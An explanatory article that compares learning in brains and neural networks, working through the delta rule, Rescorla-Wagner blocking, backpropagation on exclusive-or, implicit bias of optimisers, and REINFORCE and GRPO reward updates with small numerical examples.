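# Gradient descent and reward-based correlation as the basis of learning in brains and machines

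## What it means to say that brains and machines learn the same way

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units, called artificial neurons, with adjustable connections between them. Today's best-known AI systems, from chatbots to programs that play Go, are networks of this kind. They get their abilities from training, which starts with more or less random connections and changes them a little at a time until the output is good. Most neuroscientists think that animals also learn largely through changes in the connections between nerve cells. Many researchers have concluded that learning is fundamentally the same process in brains and machines. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "the same".

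### Neurons, weights and scores

A biological neuron receives signals from other neurons through branching fibres called dendrites. If these signals add up to enough in the cell body, the neuron sends an electrical pulse (a spike) down another fibre, the axon, towards other neurons. The junction between one neuron's axon and the next neuron is a synapse. Spikes at some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to spike, while spikes at others make it less likely, and stronger synapses have a larger effect. Neuroscientists call a lasting change in synaptic strength plasticity.

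An artificial neuron keeps only the arithmetic. In the version that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used, unit *j* takes the output $y_i$ of every unit that feeds into it, multiplies each by a number $w_{ji}$, the weight of that connection, and adds up the results:

$$x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ji}$$

An S-shaped function then squeezes the total into an output between 0 and 1:

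$$y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

The weight plays the part of synaptic strength. Chemistry, the shape of the cell and the timing of individual spikes all drop out.

One of the networks in that paper takes a row of six units, each on or off, and reports whether the row is symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any evidence either way, so connecting the inputs directly to the output cannot work. The network needs "hidden" units in between, and the task doesn't specify what those units should do. Training began with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and ran 1,425 times through all 64 possible rows. The network learned its own solution, which used two hidden units. For each of them, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, such as 14.2 and −14.2 for the two ends of the row. The inputs from a symmetrical row therefore cancel to zero and leave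 both hidden units off, while any other row turns one of them on, and that unit suppresses the output. A representation is a pattern of internal activity that encodes some feature of the input, as these two units encode asymmetry.

Training needs a number to improve. When the right answers are available, that number is usually a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The 1986 paper took the difference between each actual output $y$ and the desired output $d$, squared it, and added up the squares over all output units *j* and all training cases *c*:

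$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2$$

The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every layer by passing error signals backwards through the network.

A reward is a less informative signal, because it is a single number that scores an outcome but doesn't show what the right action would have been. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods in AI, gives the example of a chess player who learns that the game is lost, but not which moves lost it. Brains and machines both face this problem of credit assignment, which is working out which moves, neurons or weights were responsible for a result.

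### Where the signal comes from

The textbook way to train a network is with labelled examples. Someone labels pictures "cat" or "non-cat", and training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels, in the hope that it will also label new pictures correctly.

Labelling data takes work, which much of modern AI avoids by having the network predict the data itself. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, gets most of its training by predicting the next word in a text, which already contains the right answer.

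In reinforcement learning, there is no right answer to compare the network's output with. The network is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The reward can come from people who rate the system's behaviour or from a program. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, that program may be another neural network, trained to predict how a human would rate the behaviour.

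Researchers disagree about how different these settings are. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that learning from labelled answers does not happen in nature: "Squirrels don't go to school." The philosopher Rothschild (2026) quotes this remark in *The New Associationism* and accepts that it holds for literal labels, but thinks it misses their purpose, which is to evaluate and correct the system's current guess. The correction can also come from other sources, including the raw data or intermediate computations during learning. On his account, even game-playing systems depend on such corrective feedback, and the settings differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce it.

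The comparison between brains and machines rests on a simple idea that fits both. A system tries something, and a signal indicates how well it went. Connections associated with success then grow stronger, and those associated with failure grow weaker.

### From the puzzle box to backpropagation

The idea is older than the computer. The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat happened to work a latch, and watched them get faster at escaping. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) explained such results with the law of effect. Responses that are closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction strengthens it more. He placed the connection at the synapse, although he admitted that what physically changes there "remains a matter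 for hypothesis". He also saw that delay makes learning harder, which is part of the credit assignment problem that computer scientists took up decades later. If the door opened one second after the cat turned a button, he wrote, the cat would learn quickly, but with a delay of five hundred seconds it would almost certainly never learn.

Thorndike distinguished what satisfies an animal from what is good for it. Overeating and drunkenness, for example, satisfy people but are not good for them. His theory also did not require the animal to have the reward in mind. According to the psychologist Hearst, the reward in this theory only stamps in a bond between situation and response, and the animal does not learn to expect anything.

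In his 1949 book *The Organization of Behavior*, the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a more definite rule for how synapses change. When one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first more effective at firing the second. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, finds an early version of this rule in Hebb's 1932 master's thesis, and cites a 1977 letter in which Hebb wrote that he had only made a widely held idea more operational. The idea was far from a consensus, though. In 1924 Karl Lashley, who supervised Hebb's doctorate, had listed learning through reduced resistance at the synapse among the "unsubstantiated beliefs" of the field.

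Hebb's rule ignores the outcome, which mattered most in the puzzle box. Two neurons active together during a blunder strengthen their synapse just as surely as two active together during a good move. The rule was therefore a weak theory of how a large network could learn from its mistakes, but it inspired the first artificial networks in the late 1950s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*. By the 1960s researchers could train a network with only an input layer and an output layer. They knew that harder problems needed hidden layers, but they had no effective way to train those.

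Rumelhart and colleagues demonstrated backpropagation on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. They acknowledged that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of the method. The network received a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt") and was trained to output the relative. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, it also got the other four right. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input carried no information about what any two people had in common. Yet after training, one hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family.

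The paper ends by calling the procedure, in its current form, "not a plausible model of learning in brains", and recommends a search for more plausible ways of doing gradient descent. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and by then a neuroscientist, agreed with the inventors on this point when he attacked the enthusiasm for such models. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, called most neural nets "unrealistic in important respects", and Quanta Magazine quotes his verdict that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". The magazine also gives the usual reasons for that view. Backpropagation runs forwards and then backwards, which is easy to arrange in a computer but not in tissue. The backward phase also uses the weights of connections elsewhere in the network, whereas a neuron has access only to the signals that reach it. Theorists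 have since proposed several circuits that might overcome these obstacles.

### Three claims under one sentence

"Brains and machines learn the same way" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

1. Both processes improve a score by making small changes to connections.
2. Both use the same algorithm to work out what those changes should be.
3. Both end up with the same representations, or the same goals.

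The claim about improving a score risks being true of everything. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) raise this worry in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, which proposes that the brain optimises "cost functions" (called losses here). Physicists often describe the laws of nature as minimising a quantity, they note, and evolution optimises too. They therefore make a more specific claim that could turn out to be false, which is that the brain has mechanisms that assign credit through many layers of neurons, and further mechanisms that fix which scores each part of it improves. Evidence against such a claim might look like the findings Vaccar reports in *Does the brain learn in the same way that machines learn?* Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh point to changes in neural activity during learning that optimisation does not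 readily explain, including large changes unrelated to the task.

Rothschild defends a version of the same claim. He argues that if AI systems prove to be useful models of human learning, they support the view that a gradual, error-driven process accounts for much of human learning across many domains. He acknowledges that AI training relies on algorithms with no known biological implementation, and he bases the analogy on what the learning accomplishes so that it doesn't depend on those algorithms.

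Many algorithms can improve the same score. The crudest nudges a single weight, checks whether the loss went down, keeps or reverses the change, and moves on to the next weight. Another nudges all the weights at once and measures the overall change in loss, which is a very noisy guide to the effect of any one weight because all the others changed too. Nudging the activity of whole neurons instead reduces the noise, because a network has far fewer neurons than connections. Backpropagation computes the effect of every weight directly. Marblestone and colleagues compare these methods to argue that the brain needs something more efficient than trial nudges, and that may well be right. But showing that an animal's synapses change so as to raise its reward would be consistent with every one of these methods.

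Whether the brain uses backpropagation, or something close to it, therefore needs separate evidence, and the question remains open. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) argues that brains must rely on different mechanisms because global gradient signals are unavailable in neural tissue. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) reports that recordings of people's brain responses diverge from the backward error signals of a vision network, but cautions that this type of brain scan cannot resolve learning signals at single synapses.

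Even if brains and machines used the same learning algorithm, that would not determine what they learn, because an algorithm for lowering a loss specifies neither the loss nor the network it starts from. A commenter on *Brains and backprop*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of children learning to talk. If children rely mostly on inborn grammatical instincts to narrow down what a sentence means, then learning that they run backpropagation on every sentence they hear would reveal little about how their grammatical knowledge works. The same commenter cites Geoffrey Hinton's "capsule" networks. These train by backpropagation, as standard vision networks do, but Hinton designed them because he thought that standard networks do not represent three-dimensional objects as people do. The choice of loss matters too. A duckling forms a template of its parent, and Marblestone and colleagues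 suggest that the template then generates targets for learning other skills, such as foraging. Copying the duckling's algorithm without its template would not reproduce its behaviour.

Goals need separate treatment from representations, since two systems could represent the same features of the world and pursue different goals. Thorndike believed he had the law of learning, but he thought that only observation could determine with any precision what satisfies a given animal.

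### Why the answer matters to people

Comparing how brains and machines learn is of interest partly for forecasting AI progress. *Brains and backprop* treats whether the brain implements backpropagation as a question that a single discovery could settle, and as a test of whether human intelligence depends on some "secret sauce" that AI still lacks. On this view, if brains already use the algorithm that powers deep learning, there is less left to invent. Rothschild reasons in the other direction and uses the success of AI as evidence about human minds.

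The most contested inferences are from animals and people to what a trained AI system wants or knows. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) introduces reinforcement learning from human feedback with the words "Think operant conditioning like a mouse in a maze." In this method, people rate a model's outputs and training then favours the kind they rated well. Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's actions. The comparison is a fair first description of the training procedure, but it also invites an inference about goals, that because the mouse wants the cheese, the model must want the approval. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning rewards an AI for doing what the trainer wants, while why the AI does it remains largely unknown. The mouse's behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. If the cheese has always been to the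 left of the junction, a mouse that always turns left may be after the cheese, or it may just have acquired a habit of turning left.

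## How gradient descent turns errors into weight changes

A single artificial neuron is enough to reproduce the mouse's ambiguity, and it is small enough to work through by hand. The simplest kind, a linear unit, leaves out the S-shaped function and outputs the weighted sum of its inputs:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The loss on one example is half the squared difference between the target $t$ and the output:

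$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-y)^2$$

If the weight $w_i$ increases slightly, the output changes by that increase times $x_i$, because $x_i$ is the number that the weight multiplies. The loss changes by $-(t-y)$ for each unit of change in the output. Multiplying the two gives the gradient for that weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -(t-y)\,x_i$$

Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction:

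$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t-y)\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The weight change is therefore learning rate × error × input, where the error is the target minus the output. When the output is too low, the rule raises the weights of the positive inputs. It leaves the weight of a zero input unchanged, since that input contributed nothing to the error. Engineers call this the delta rule, or the Widrow-Hoff rule after the two researchers who published it in 1960. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* notes that the rule is mathematically equivalent to linear regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a line to data.

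Averaged over many examples (angle brackets mean an average), the rule becomes:

$$\langle\Delta w_i\rangle = \eta\,\big(\langle t\,x_i\rangle - \langle y\,x_i\rangle\big)$$

The first term is the correlation between the input and the target, loosely meaning their average product. The second term subtracts the part that the current weights already predict, which leaves the correlation between the input and the remaining error. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) derive the same difference for linear networks with a hidden layer.

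### An incidental input

Suppose the unit has to predict whether a lamp is lit. The first input is 1 when the lamp's switch is on. The second measures the click that the switch makes, on a scale where the click reads 2. In training, the switch and the click always occur together and the lamp always lights, so the inputs are always (1, 2) and the target is always 1. With weights that start at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, training goes as follows:

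| Updates so far | Weights (switch, click) | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.15, 0.3) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.175, 0.35) | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| In the limit | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0 |

The final output is correct, but the switch supplies only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 of it, while the click supplies 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The click supplies more because its larger reading makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that weight. If the click were measured on a scale where it read 0.5, the shares would be reversed, regardless of which input causes the outcome.

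The output is correct as long as the switch and the click occur together. If someone oils the switch so that it turns on silently, the inputs become (1, 0) and the output falls to 0.2, although the lamp is lit. If someone plays a recording of the click with the switch off, the inputs become (0, 2) and the output is 0.8, although the lamp is dark. More training on the original example would not help, because its error is already zero.

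Training on the separated cases does help. The silent switch, with target 1, produces an error of 0.8 and raises the first weight from 0.2 to 0.28. The recording, with target 0, produces an error of −0.8 and lowers the second weight from 0.4 to 0.24. Repeating the two cases moves the weights towards (1, 0), the only values that give the right output in both cases. So the rule can find the cause here, but only if the training data separate the cause from the input that usually accompanies it.

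### Blocking

When the click and the light occur together, the delta rule strengthens the click's weight only if there is still an error to correct, whereas a rule that followed raw correlation would strengthen it every time. Suppose the unit trains first on the silent switch, until its weights are (1, 0), and the click is added afterwards. The output is then already 1, so the error is zero and the click's weight stays at zero however often the click and the light occur together. Likewise, a unit that had first learned to predict the light from the click alone would learn nothing about the switch when it was added later.

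Psychologists found this effect in animals and call it blocking. In the best-known version of the experiment Kamin (1967) describes in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, rats first learned that a noise came before a foot shock they could not avoid. They then received the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. When the light later came on alone, they showed little fear of it, although it had repeatedly come before the shock. Kamin concluded that an animal learns only when the outcome surprises it. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, add that changing the outcome in the second phase, for instance by making it larger or smaller, restores learning about the added cue.

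In the early 1970s Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation. Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, who joined Wagner's laboratory in 1977, explains how small the change was. Earlier theorists had calculated a separate error for each cue, as the difference between the most that the outcome could support, $\lambda$, and that cue's own strength, $V_X$. Rescorla and Wagner subtracted the combined strength of all the cues present:

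$$\Delta V_X = \beta\,\big(\lambda - \textstyle\sum_i V_i\big)$$

This is the delta rule in other notation. The strengths $V$ are the weights, $\lambda$ is the target, the sum is the output, and $\beta$ is the learning rate. The input does not appear because it is 1 for a present cue, and the strength of an absent cue does not change. The full model also lets the learning rate vary with the cue and the outcome.

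The equation also predicts that cues can lose strength even when a reward follows them every time. If two cues are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, and are then presented together with the usual single reward, they jointly predict 2 but only 1 arrives. The error is −1, so both cues should lose strength. Rescorla ran this experiment, and *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* reports that the animals responded less to each cue afterwards. A rule that simply strengthened whatever came before a reward would predict stronger responses.

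Dudhabhate and Costa note that the model does not represent time within a trial, and that it cannot explain why an animal is slow to learn about a cue it has often met without consequence. Blocking has been found in species from humans to honeybees, but *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* mentions researchers who had difficulty reproducing it in rats. The model describes behaviour rather than neurons, so its success does not show how synapses calculate the error, or whether they do. Sharp writes that Rescorla and Wagner avoided discussing neurons because they considered it premature.

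### Why one layer is not enough

Some problems defeat the delta rule however much data it gets. Many staircases have a lamp with a switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lamp is lit in half the cases where switch 1 is up and half the cases where it is down, and the same is true of switch 2, so neither switch alone gives any information about the lamp. A linear unit with an adjustable constant added to its output settles on 0.5 for every row. Every output is then off by 0.5, but the positive and negative errors cancel in the average for each weight, so the gradient is zero and learning stops.

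Two hidden units solve the problem. Unit A counts the switches that are up. Unit B also counts them but outputs only the amount above 1, or zero if there is none, so it responds only when both switches are up. An output of A − 2B is correct in all four rows. B encodes a combination that neither input shows by itself, as the hidden units for symmetry did in Rumelhart and colleagues' network.

A network has to find such units by training, and the difficulty is that the data contain no target for a hidden unit. Backpropagation calculates an error for each one from the error at the output. Suppose training has reached the point where all four weights from the switches are 1 and the output is A − B. The network then gets only the last row wrong. One update on that row, with a learning rate of 0.1 and B's threshold held at 1, works like this:

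1. **Forward pass.** Both switches are up, so A outputs 2, B outputs 1, and the network outputs 2 − 1 = 1.
2. **Error at the output.** The target is 0, so the error is 0 − 1 = −1.
3. **Error passed back.** Each hidden unit receives the output error multiplied by the weight that connects it to the output. A receives −1 × 1 = −1, which means that it should have been less active. B receives −1 × −1 = +1, which means that it should have been more active, since its activity lowers the output.
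4. **Update.** Each weight changes by learning rate × error at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit. A's output weight changes by 0.1 × −1 × 2 and falls to 0.8, while B's changes by 0.1 × −1 × 1 and falls to −1.1. The weights from the switches fall to 0.9 for A and rise to 1.1 for B.

On the same row, A now outputs 1.8 and B outputs 1.2, so the network outputs 0.8 × 1.8 − 1.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, far closer to 0 than before. But on the rows with one switch up, where the network had been exactly right, it now outputs 0.61 instead of 1. This is why training takes small steps and keeps returning to all the examples.

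In general, if $f$ is the function that turns a unit's total input $x_k$ into its output, the error $\delta_k$ at hidden unit *k* is

$$\delta_k = f'(x_k)\sum_j w_{jk}\,\delta_j$$

where *j* runs over the units that *k* feeds into, and the weight from unit *i* to unit *k* changes by $\eta\,\delta_k\,y_i$. The slope $f'(x_k)$ measures how strongly the unit responds to a small change in its input. It was 1 for both hidden units above, and it would have been 0 for B if B had been silent, in which case B's incoming weights would not have changed. In a deeper network the procedure applies the same formula again, one layer at a time.

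The rule at each connection is still error times input. Backpropagation also changes the hidden units themselves until their activity is useful for reducing the error, a step that Hebb's rule lacks. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, calls Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter" as an account of how deep networks learn, since it picks up regularities in which neurons are active together but cannot fit the early layers to a distant goal. O'Reilly is arguing for a rival theory, in which the cortex approximates backpropagation, but the staircase lamp example supports him on this point. Marblestone and colleagues point out that some forms of Hebbian learning do find the main patterns of variation in the input, which amounts to minimising the error in reconstructing that input. That goal is useful, but it doesn't involve the lamp.

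The single unit could start with zero weights, but a network with hidden layers needs a different starting point. In a two-layer network of the kind above, if every weight is zero, the hidden units output zero and the errors passed back are also zero, so the weights never change. The hidden units also need to start with different weights from one another. Zhang and colleagues prove that two hidden units with equal weights receive equal updates, so they stay equal and contribute no more than a single unit could. Random starting weights avoid both problems.

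### Predicting the next token

Language models learn from text by the same procedure. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_k$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If token *c* comes next in the text, the loss is $-\log p_c$, which is zero when the model was certain of that token and grows as its probability shrinks. Substituting the formula for $p_c$ gives

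$$L = -z_c + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term contributes −1 to the gradient, but only for the token that occurred. The second contributes $p_k$ for every token. The gradient for each score is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - o_k$$

where $o_k$ is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others. This is the predicted probability minus what occurred. Gradient descent moves each score the opposite way, so the correction is again target minus output.

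Suppose a model has read "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.4, and everything else 0.1 in total. If the text continues with "Canberra", the gradient is −0.5 for the "Canberra" score and +0.4 for the "Sydney" score, so the update raises the first and lowers the second. Backpropagation carries these differences back through the layers to every weight in the model. If the text wrongly continues with "Sydney", the update raises the "Sydney" score instead, because the target is whatever the text contains. Over many such sentences, the corrections average to zero when the probabilities match the frequencies. For example, if nine in ten texts continue with "Canberra", its average correction is zero when its probability is 0.9.

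This is learning from error rather than reward, because every token's score gets its own correction, even if the model would almost never have produced that token. A reward would be a single number for the token the model did produce.

### Which solution gradient descent finds

In the example of the switch and the click, any pair of weights that satisfies $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ gives zero error on the training data, including (1, 0), which uses only the switch, and (0, 0.5), which uses only the click. Large networks have far more weights than they need to fit their data, so they also have many such solutions, and the training procedure determines which one they reach.

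For a linear unit, the solution that training reaches can be calculated exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with the same numbers. On a graph with one weight along each axis, the solutions form a straight line. Every update is a multiple of the input (1, 2), which points at right angles to that line. Training that starts at zero therefore ends at the point on the line closest to zero, (0.2, 0.4), which is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Training that starts at (0.5, 0) ends at (0.6, 0.2) instead.

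The preference changes if the network computes the same function in a different way. Zhao replaces each weight with the square of an adjustable number and runs gradient descent on those numbers. Weights now move very slowly near zero and faster as they grow, so the network tends to rely on a single input. The closer the starting values are to zero, the closer the final weights are to (0, 0.5), where the output depends only on the click. The preference also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. In this example, both weights then move by equal amounts and end up at one third each.

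| Training method | Weights (switch, click) | Click's share of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the weights | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| Gradient descent on their square roots | (0, 0.5) | 1 |
| Adam | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 |

All three methods fit the data perfectly, but none of them finds (1, 0), the solution that would still work if the switch were oiled. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias because it isn't written into the loss. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers how it relates to the old principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. The resemblance depends on what counts as simple. Small weights are simple in one sense, but here they spread the credit over two inputs, while the sparser solution in the second row relies only on the wrong input. Zhao cautions that an implicit bias does not guarantee good performance on new data.

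Exact results for networks with hidden layers are much harder to obtain. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a complete description only for networks of one or two neurons and data with sufficiently many input dimensions. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies another simplified kind of network and explains that the solution depends on the starting weights. When the steps are not infinitely small, the solution also depends on the step size and the whole path that training takes.

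Zhang and colleagues find that gradient descent often learns first what a network with a single hidden unit could do, then what two could do, and so on. The loss stays flat for a while, drops quickly, and goes flat again. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, this happens because the weights at first grow exponentially, at a rate set by the strength of the correlation they are learning. If one pattern in the data is twice as strong as another, the weights for the stronger pattern have grown a hundredfold by the time those for the weaker have grown tenfold. They observe similar stages in other architectures, including simplified versions of the attention layers in language models, although part of their explanation is heuristic. Larger starting weights can make the stages disappear.

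If gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, it should matter a great deal whether that pattern is a cause or only correlated with one. Two recent papers appear to disagree about whether this tendency is harmful. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on artificial data in which two features helped predict the answer. Networks trained with gradient descent relied on one feature, while those trained with Adam used both and came closer to the best possible predictor. Adam also did better on six standard datasets that contain misleading correlations.

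Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, find that the result can go either way. Muon is a newer optimiser, used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, that gives all the patterns in a layer's gradient equal strength. The researchers took images of handwritten digits and added one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. They then tested the trained networks on images where the digit and the pixel indicated different answers. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent, run on small random batches of images, relied more on the digit, and those trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. On images without the pixel, gradient descent did better at first, but Muon did better when the researchers had made the training pixel brighter. The order of learning would predict this change, since a bright enough pixel becomes the stronger pattern and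 gradient descent learns it first. It may also explain the disagreement, if the misleading features in the six datasets were the strong ones.

In one case from the same paper, the choice of optimiser determined whether a network learned a general rule. The network had seven input channels and seven output channels, and the task was the same for every input-output pairing, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. Gradient descent produced a network that also handled the pairings not in its training, whereas a simplified form of Muon produced one that memorised the 14 and failed on most of the others. Both networks reached essentially zero training error, so the difference was not visible in their final losses.

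## How a reward changes a policy

The delta rule needs a target, which a reward does not supply, so learning from reward needs another way to find the gradient. In 1992 Ronald Williams, who had co-written the 1986 paper on backpropagation, published one such method, REINFORCE. PPO and GRPO, the algorithms researchers most often use to train language models with rewards, build on REINFORCE.

### From reward to gradient

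Let $\pi_\theta(a)$ be the probability that the policy gives to action *a*, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and let $R(a)$ be the reward that follows. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$$

Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient (written $\nabla$) is

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$$

This is correct but not yet usable, because the sum includes the rewards of actions that the policy did not take. The way out is a fact about logarithms: $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, and therefore $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting this gives

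$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the actions that the policy itself takes. The network can now estimate the gradient by acting. It takes one action, observes the reward, and changes its weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. This doesn't require the derivative of the reward. Ma points out in *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)* that the learner only has to observe the reward, not know its formula, so the reward can come from a person's verdict or a computer program's.

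The direction $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero, because a policy cannot make all its actions more likely at once. In symbols, $\sum_a \pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\sum_a\pi = \nabla 1 = 0$. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and here the second part vanishes. The expected update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\ \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big)$$

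REINFORCE correlates the actions a policy happened to take with how well they turned out. Thorndike's law of effect described much the same process in words.

### A mouse with one weight

Suppose a mouse at a junction turns left with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where a single number $\theta$ controls its choice. The action $a$ is 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn. The derivative of the action's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $a - p$. The mouse starts at $p = 0.5$. The left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0. The table leaves out the learning rate.

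| Turn | $a - p$ | Reward | Update | Update with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Right | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 |

Left and right turns each happen half the time, so the average update is 0.25. This equals the true gradient, because the expected reward here is $p$, and the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The update on any single trial is either 0.5, after a left turn, or 0, after a right turn.

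The last column subtracts a baseline, a reference level $b$, from the reward before multiplying. This doesn't change the average update, because the direction that the baseline multiplies averages to zero, but it can greatly change the variance. With a baseline of 0.5, both turns give an update of 0.25, so the variance is zero. The reward for an unrewarded right turn is now below the baseline, so that turn makes a left turn more likely next time.

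Baselines matter more when all the rewards are large. If the arms gave rewards of 101 and 100, the two updates without a baseline would be 50.5 and −50. They would still average 0.25, but the mouse would need a very large number of trials to detect this average.

The usual baseline is the average reward, or a prediction of it that the system learns separately, for example by temporal-difference learning. Liu adds in *Policy Gradients* that the average is the best constant baseline only when the directions for all actions are equally large, as they are at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.9$ their sizes differ, and using the average reward of 0.9 as the baseline gives updates of 0.01 for a left turn and 0.81 for a right turn. These are noisier than the updates without a baseline (0.1 and 0), whereas a baseline of 0.1 would give an update of 0.09 for either turn.

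The complete rule for the mouse is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,(a - p)$$

If $\theta$ is a weighted sum of inputs, the change in each weight is also proportional to that weight's input, as in the delta rule. Each change then depends only on the connection's input, the behaviour of the unit it feeds, and one number broadcast to all connections, which is why theorists have proposed much the same rule for synapses.

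The average update also depends on how often the policy tries the better action, and much of the argument about language models depends on this factor. If the policy picks the better action with probability $p$ and the rewards are 1 and 0, the average update is $p(1-p)$. If the mouse turned left only once in a thousand trials, learning would start about 250 times more slowly than at $p = 0.5$, and if it never turned left it would not learn at all.

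### One reward for a long answer

A language model takes a series of actions, one for each token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The update for an answer is therefore the sum of the updates for its tokens, all multiplied by the same reward. Liu calls this estimate unbiased but noisy, since one reward may be credited to many earlier actions that had nothing to do with it. When rewards arrive along the way, the learner can update each action using only the rewards that came after it, because the action cannot have caused the earlier ones. That does not help a language model whose only reward comes after the last token.

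GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which dates from 2024, gets its baseline by having the model answer the same question several times. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give the formula for the advantage of answer *i* in a group of *G*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

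Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, which makes the tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also uses clipping, a method from PPO that removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction (often 20%) away from its value when the model produced the answers.

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question four times and gets it right twice. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5. Three of the answers happen to contain the phrase "Let us begin", which has no effect on the arithmetic.

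| Answer | Reward | Advantage | "Let us begin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | no |

The phrase receives +1, +1 and −1, a total of +1, so this update makes it more likely even though it had no effect on the results. The update also makes a correct reasoning step in answer 3 less likely, because a mistake just after it made the result wrong.

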